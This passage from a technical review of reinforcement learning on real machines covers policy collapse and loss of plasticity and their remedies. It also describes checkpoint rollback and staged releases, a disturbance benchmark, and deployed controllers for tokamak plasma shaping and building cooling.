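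The accounts agree that too much training on each batch of experience can do harm. Moalla and colleagues found that more passes over each batch brought collapse sooner, and Beukman and colleagues found that more passes lowered the plateau when the limit on policy change was loose. Shrinking $\sigma$ may do similar harm, because it turns an ordinary change in the weights into a large change in the policy.

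### Remedies

Weight regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, which steadily pulls them towards zero. Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues proposed, resets the units that contribute least. It keeps a running utility score $u$ for each unit:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

The sum covers the unit's outgoing weights, so a unit that is usually inactive or has weak connections scores low. After each update, the algorithm may replace the lowest-scoring unit with a new one that has random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. The new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first, and the algorithm doesn't replace it for a set number of updates, to give it time to become useful. With the settings for the ant, the algorithm replaces about one of the 256 units in each layer every 39 updates.

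| Remedy | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| Matched Adam coefficients | Delayed the ant's collapse but did not prevent it |
| Weight regularisation, with matched Adam | Largely preserved plasticity, but very small weights kept the ant from committing to good behaviour |
| Continual backpropagation with slight weight regularisation | The ant kept improving for 50 million steps at constant friction |
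| Penalty on changes to the features between batches | Ended collapse on two Atari games |
| Learning rate proportional to $\sigma^2$ | No collapse, but a reward slightly above 2,000, against about 4,000 for other methods |
| Resetting $\sigma$ to its initial value | An arm with a locked joint relearned its task within 100 iterations |
| More parallel simulations | Continued improvement over a trillion steps |

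The ant experiments usually combine two problems, policy collapse and a lost ability to adapt to new friction. Lowering the learning rate stopped the collapse but did not restore the ability to adapt.

Researchers disagree over whether continual backpropagation is better than plain weight regularisation. Dohare and colleagues found that it performed better overall. Grieco and colleagues point out that this comparison used policies that were still exploring, with different amounts of noise. When Grieco and colleagues switched the noise off, as engineers often do for deployment, the policy trained with continual backpropagation earned 20 per cent less reward than the one trained with weight regularisation alone. Dohare and colleagues also report that, without some weight regularisation, continual backpropagation was very sensitive to its settings.

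Moalla and colleagues proposed the penalty on feature changes, which extends PPO's limit from the policy's outputs to the network's internal representation. They tried it on the tasks with the worst collapse and did not tune its strength carefully. They also let the policy and the value function share most of one network. Sharing helped in games with frequent rewards, but in *Gravitar*, where rewards are rare, it ruined the policy's representation.

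The remedy that takes the most computation is to collect more data per update. Beukman and colleagues increased the number of parallel simulations from about 2,000 to more than a million, spread over 128 graphics processors, and kept the learning rate and the size of each training portion fixed where computing time allowed. On a large set of simulated physics puzzles, the standard configuration stalled after fewer than ten billion steps and then got worse, while the larger one was still improving at a trillion. They tested only tasks with frequent rewards and left those with rare rewards to future work.

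A million wall robots would each need to drive for 28 hours to collect a trillion steps. A single robot can collect more experience before each update, but halving the noise takes about four times as much data. The robot then adapts about a quarter as often, which weakens the main reason for learning in service. Holding the policy closer to its earlier versions also slows adaptation.

Of these experiments, only the one that reset $\sigma$ used hardware, and its training still took place in simulation. Grieco and colleagues locked the base joint of the simulated arm, continued training for 500 iterations and compared a reset of $\sigma$ with three levels of an ordinary bonus for random actions. They then ran one frozen policy per method on a real Franka arm, with 50 target points each. The policy trained with the reset averaged 0.045, and the others averaged between −0.009 and −0.013. If the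 arm's orientation were perfect, these scores would correspond to misses of about 5 centimetres with the reset and 12 centimetres without it.

The reported significance tests treat the 50 points as the sample. Since each method was represented by only one network, the tests show that these four networks differ, and the simulated comparison over 30 seeds is better evidence about the methods. The experiment also did not test whether learning on the arm is safe. The reset policy relearned its task in 100 iterations, which amount to nearly ten million simulated steps, or about 55 hours for one arm acting 50 times a second. A real arm would make large random movements during that time, because the remedy is to raise the exploration noise. Continual backpropagation is less disruptive, since its new units initially have no effect on the robot's behaviour.

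### Saved checkpoints and staged releases

The ant at constant friction is the most worrying case for a safety engineer because its environment never changed. The policy at 3 million steps would have passed a test that the policy at 20 million steps would have failed. A safety test therefore applies only to the network as it was when tested, even if the machine and its surroundings stay the same.

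The simplest protection is to save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and return to an earlier one when performance drops. Suppose the wall robot normally fails 2 per cent of its runs, and the operator restores the last good checkpoint whenever more than five of the latest 50 runs fail. Chance alone would trigger this in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 50 runs. If the policy suddenly starts to fail half the time, the sixth failure triggers a rollback after about 12 runs. Six failures may be acceptable if the robot only stops outside the zone, but not if it collides with something, since restoring a checkpoint cannot repair a broken robot.

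Staged updates let engineers discover a collapse before the new policy reaches most of the robots. One copy of the network learns while a frozen copy, which cannot collapse through further training, controls the robots. Engineers test each candidate in simulation, then on a few robots with a safety filter, and only then release it to the rest. This works poorly with PPO because some robot has to run each new, untested version to collect the next batch of experience. Methods that can learn from another policy's experience avoid this problem, but they then learn little about the effects of anything their own policy would do differently.

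Engineers can also look for trouble inside the network before it affects behaviour by tracking the share of inactive units, the feature rank, $\sigma$ and how far the probability ratios exceed PPO's limit, all without moving the robot. Moalla and colleagues tested plasticity more directly. They copied the network at intervals, trained each copy for a fixed time to imitate a randomly initialised network, and measured the remaining error, which rose sharply around the collapse. A checkpoint with a good reward but a poor result on this test can still do its job, but it should not be the starting point for further learning, because resuming from it with the same settings is likely to lead to the same failure.

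Rollback is least reliable when the environment has changed since the checkpoint. Suppose the wall robot's brakes gradually lose 30 per cent of their force, and the learning policy adapts by braking 29 centimetres from the wall instead of 22. The policy then collapses, and the operator restores a checkpoint that passed all its tests but dates from when the brakes were new. The old policy starts braking too late, so the robot hits the wall, as it would have with a frozen policy.

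A more recent checkpoint would fit the worn brakes better, but its network may already have been deteriorating. Engineers can reduce this conflict by saving each checkpoint with the conditions in which it worked, such as the measured braking force, and restoring only one that matches the machine's present state. If none matches, they can limit the robot's speed. At half a metre per second, the worn brakes need 5.7 centimetres to stop the robot, so if the policy still starts braking 22 centimetres from the wall, the robot stops about 16 centimetres away, short of its zone but without crashing.

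## How two working systems deal with all four obstacles at once

A real machine can have delayed sensor readings and worn parts, and make mistakes that can't be undone, all at the same time. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested such problems together in a three-level benchmark that combines most of the disturbances from their separate experiments, on the same four simulated bodies.

| Disturbance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
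|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of observations, and again of actions | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
| Delay of rewards | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| Steps for which the simulator holds each action | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Noise on readings and actions (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Chance that a sensor sticks, and for how long | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
| Chance that a sensor drops out, and for how long | 1%, 1 step | 5%, 5 steps | 10%, 10 steps |
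| Meaningless extra readings | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Length of the pole on the cart (normally 1.0) | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 |

The two delays add up, so even at the easy level an action takes effect six steps after the state it responds to. At the hard level, a sensor has a 10 per cent chance per step of sticking for ten steps, so it is stuck about half the time.

The next table gives the scores of the two algorithms as a share of their scores without disturbances. Both faced the disturbances throughout training.

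| Body | D4PG, easy | D4PG, hard | DMPO, easy | DMPO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 79% | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| Cart with pole | 56% | 13% | 54% | 16% |
| Two-legged walker | 52% | 6% | 49% | 6% |
| Humanoid | 11% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

These scores measure only reward, and the benchmark leaves out safety constraints, so a policy with a good score could still have caused accidents. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also describe the algorithms as naive learners not designed for these difficulties, so the results don't show that a specialised method would fail.

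Learning from recorded data was harder still. The researchers recorded policies of moderate quality at the easy level and trained new agents on the recordings alone. The humanoid's policy was too poor to produce usable recordings. An algorithm that imitates the better recorded actions learned something useful on the four-legged robot but failed on the cart and the walker, and an offline version of D4PG failed everywhere. Google Research's *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* notes that learning from recorded data often fails to beat the existing controller because the data are scarce, poor or too uniform.

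Published scores that improve on the original tasks are hard to find. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) adapted the walker and the four-legged robot, but replaced the sensor readings with camera images, which removed the sensor noise and changed the problem. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) makes the more basic objection that such suites simulate some difficulties of real tasks without addressing real problems directly. Two controllers that ran on real equipment, one for fusion plasma and one for cooling buildings, give better evidence of what it takes to overcome the obstacles together.

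### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot plasma away from its walls. Physicists often want a tall, narrow plasma because it keeps its heat better, but such a plasma is unstable. If it moves slightly up or down, the movement grows until the controller corrects it or the plasma is lost. This loss, called a disruption, can damage the machine.

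In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. Each policy received 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of all 19 control coils every 0.1 milliseconds.

This rate is high in absolute terms but not compared with how fast the plasma moves. The most unstable plasma tested had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second, so an uncorrected movement grew by about 15 per cent in each time step. The tilt of the metre-long pole from the section on time steps would take about 45 milliseconds to grow by as much, so 10,000 actions a second for this plasma correspond to roughly 22 a second for the pole. The length of the time step relative to the plasma's motion may explain why the training did not run into the collapse of the Q-function.

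The computer had only 50 microseconds, half of each time step, to run the policy. Degrave and colleagues therefore kept the policy network small enough to fit in the processor's fast memory and checked the timing of every compiled policy before using it. The critic, which estimates the value of actions, runs only during training, so it could be larger and have a memory, which let it infer what the measurements did not show and account for delays. Training with a critic that had no memory made the policy clearly worse, even when that critic had almost five times as many parameters.

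All the learning took place in a simulator, so losing the plasma during training did no damage. Five thousand copies of the simulator ran in parallel, and training usually took one to three days. During training, the policy chose each action using the observation from the previous step, and the simulation included the measured delays and noise of the sensors and power supplies. For most experiments, the researchers also used domain randomisation, varying the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution within ranges taken from earlier experiments. The policy did not receive these values.

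The simulator did not model how heat and current spread through the plasma, and the researchers knew that its predictions were poor under some plasma conditions. They ended an episode with a large penalty when the plasma reached those conditions or the system exceeded an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current. The power supplies could also get stuck and deliver no current for a while if the requested voltage was too low when a coil's current changed direction. The researchers added a penalty for currents near zero, and the policy learned to request a higher voltage while reversing a current.

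These penalties shaped the policy during training but did not check its commands on the real machine. The discount factor of 0.99 per step gave the policy an effective horizon of about ten milliseconds, which is long compared with the growth time of the instability but short for a slow drift. Degrave and colleagues state that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. They recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic interlock for tokamaks that cannot tolerate disruptions.

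In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy at a set time. The researchers kept the network's weights fixed and switched off its exploration noise. They aimed to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes and the shape within 2 centimetres of the target.

| Plasma | Error in current | Error in shape |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes, over 0.9 seconds | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
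| Very tall plasma | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Heated plasma, in a shape planned for the ITER reactor | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Reversed D shape | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads escaping particles over several places | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

All the errors were within the target. The method for reconstructing the plasma's shape is accurate only to about one centimetre, so the smallest shape errors are at the limit of what the researchers could measure. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the experiment. These individual demonstrations don't establish a failure rate. The researchers describe only one repeat, in which a controller ran twice and behaved similarly both times before they turned on the heating.

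Some quantities, such as the plasma's height relative to its width, settled slightly away from their targets. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) addressed such lasting errors by giving the policy the error at each moment and its running total. If the plasma current stays a little too low, the total keeps growing, so even a policy without memory can detect and correct the lasting error. The team also redesigned the reward so that the worst-controlled quantity counted most. In simulation, these and other changes improved shape accuracy by up to 65 per cent and made training at least three times faster. Tracey and colleagues report that new experiments on TCV confirmed the simulated results.

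Researchers have since applied the method to other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that policies on the DIII-D tokamak reached their targets from the first discharge without further tuning. Its simulator also modelled how the plasma's kinetic properties, such as pressure, change over time, which appeared to matter a great deal for control quality. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites related studies for the EAST, HL-3, EXL-50U and KSTAR devices, at least one of them in simulation. Neural control of this kind may still be some way from everyday use. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) tested a related method on TCV and leaves routine operation to future work.

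### Cooling two buildings

The agent in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) had much more time for each decision, because it acted only once every five minutes. It controlled the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane carried out the project. At each step, the agent read 50 sensor values and set 12 quantities, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps. The reward was the negative of the energy used.

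The agent chose target values, and the equipment's own feedback controllers maintained them between decisions. This largely avoids the problem of what happens between actions. The agent still had to compare up to 100,000 combinations of settings and choose one within about a minute.

The researchers had no accurate simulator, so the agent learned from the plant's data. They had less than a year of records from the existing rule-based controller. Those records showed safe operation but were uninformative, because fixed rules choose the same settings repeatedly. The first networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load without using the agent's actions, so they were useless for choosing between actions.

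The team found this fault with a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, running two chillers at a low load uses more energy than running one, so a network that predicted no difference failed the test. The team then used the average score on such tests as the main criterion for deploying a new network. They also kept only the inputs that mattered and trained only on data from the agent's own operation, although the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data.

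Every day, the agent retrained on all the data collected so far, which grew by only about 300 samples a day. It trained ten networks to predict the energy use and 24 constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes. The training targets were measured outcomes rather than the networks' own estimates of later value, so errors could not feed back into the targets as they can in Q-learning. For each possible action $a$ and each upper limit $u$, the agent required

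$$\mu_c(a) + \sigma_c(a) \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation. Suppose the water must not exceed 45 °F. If the networks predict 44.6 °F on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the agent may choose the action. If the standard deviation is 0.6, it may not.

From the remaining actions, the agent usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of decisions, or about 14 a day, it explored by favouring promising actions whose effects were uncertain, subject to the same constraints. The standard deviation measures only how much the networks disagree, so it does not protect against a mistake that all ten share or a sudden change in the weather.

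Further protection came from outside the networks:

- The agent could not choose a combination of settings that broke any of 59 constraints on its actions.
- A set of hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, because turning one off affects the plant for at least two hours.
- The building-management system checked each command and could change it.
- The rule-based controller took over automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Staff on either side could also switch the agent off, and an operator then had to switch it back on by hand.

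Writing down the constraints was difficult. The facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list every one in advance. Some constraints contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action. The team relaxed others that forbade settings the rule-based controller regularly used.

The plant also changed during the trials. Dirt and mineral deposits make a chiller less efficient over months or years, and cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Temperature sensor readings drift, then jump when somebody recalibrates the sensors. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, and the agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F to get water at the permitted 45 °F. This saved energy, but if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F until the agent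 learned from new data or another safeguard corrected the temperature.

To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between the agent and the rule-based controller for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building. It satisfied the constraints about as often as the rule-based controller, which sometimes broke them too. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment runs close to its capacity and leaves the agent few options.

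*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments rather than a lasting, broad deployment. Luo and colleagues say their algorithm resembles the one that earlier controlled cooling in Google's data centres. The survey does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing it was more than predictive control. The difference between the two methods is small in any case, since the agent in the buildings predicted only three time steps ahead.

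Later work has added the simulator that Luo and colleagues lacked. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, use a digital twin, a simulation continually updated with measurements from the plant. They train several policies in the twin and use it to test the policies' proposed actions before experts approve them. On a real data-centre cooling system, this method used up to 4.09 per cent less energy than conventional control while still meeting the service requirements. This figure is not comparable with the savings in the two buildings, because the plants and the baselines differ. Zhang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning is still at an early stage of use in production-scale data centres, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms.

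### Where the safety came from

| | Plasma control | Cooling of buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 0.1 milliseconds | 5 minutes |
| Time to compute an action | 50 microseconds | About 1 minute |
| Where the policy learned | Simulator | The plant itself |
| Limits on actions in operation | The policy had learned to avoid unsafe states | Fixed constraints and checks by the building-management system |
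| Other controller | Conventional controller, before the handover | Rule-based controller, at any time |
| Learning in service | None | Daily retraining |

The plasma policy makes as many decisions in one second as the cooling agent makes in 35 days. This difference in speed determines which obstacles matter most. For the plasma, the main difficulties were the time step and the gap between the simulator and the machine. Training in a simulator made dangerous practice unnecessary, and the machine wears little during the second or so that the frozen policy runs. For the buildings, the main difficulties were the lack of varied data and changes in the plant. Timing was a minor problem because the time step was slow and the equipment had its own controllers.

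Both systems relied on their designers' knowledge of the equipment rather than on better algorithms. On TCV, the researchers measured the machine's delays and noise, built them into the simulator and gave the critic a memory. They trained the plasma policies with MPO, the method that DMPO extends, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly in their tests. Luo and colleagues similarly used what they knew about chillers, and concluded that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked without substantial changes.

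In the buildings, most of the protection came from the engineering around the policy. If the networks made a bad prediction, the fixed constraints still limited the command, and the rule-based controller could take over because the plant changes slowly enough for people to notice a problem. The similar rate of violations under both controllers shows that the whole system was about as safe as the old one, but not how safe the networks would have been without the safeguards. The researchers could not test this by removing one safeguard at a time, because each version would have needed its own long trial.

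On TCV, the learned policy had to keep the plasma stable by itself after the handover. In the most unstable case, an uncorrected movement of one millimetre would grow to a centimetre in about 1.6 milliseconds, or 16 time steps. No person can react that fast, so a backup would have to be automatic and able to hold the same plasma shape. Conventional controllers need substantial new design work whenever the target shape changes. Engineers would have had to develop a new one to back up the experiment with two separate plasmas, so the most novel experiment had the least backup available.
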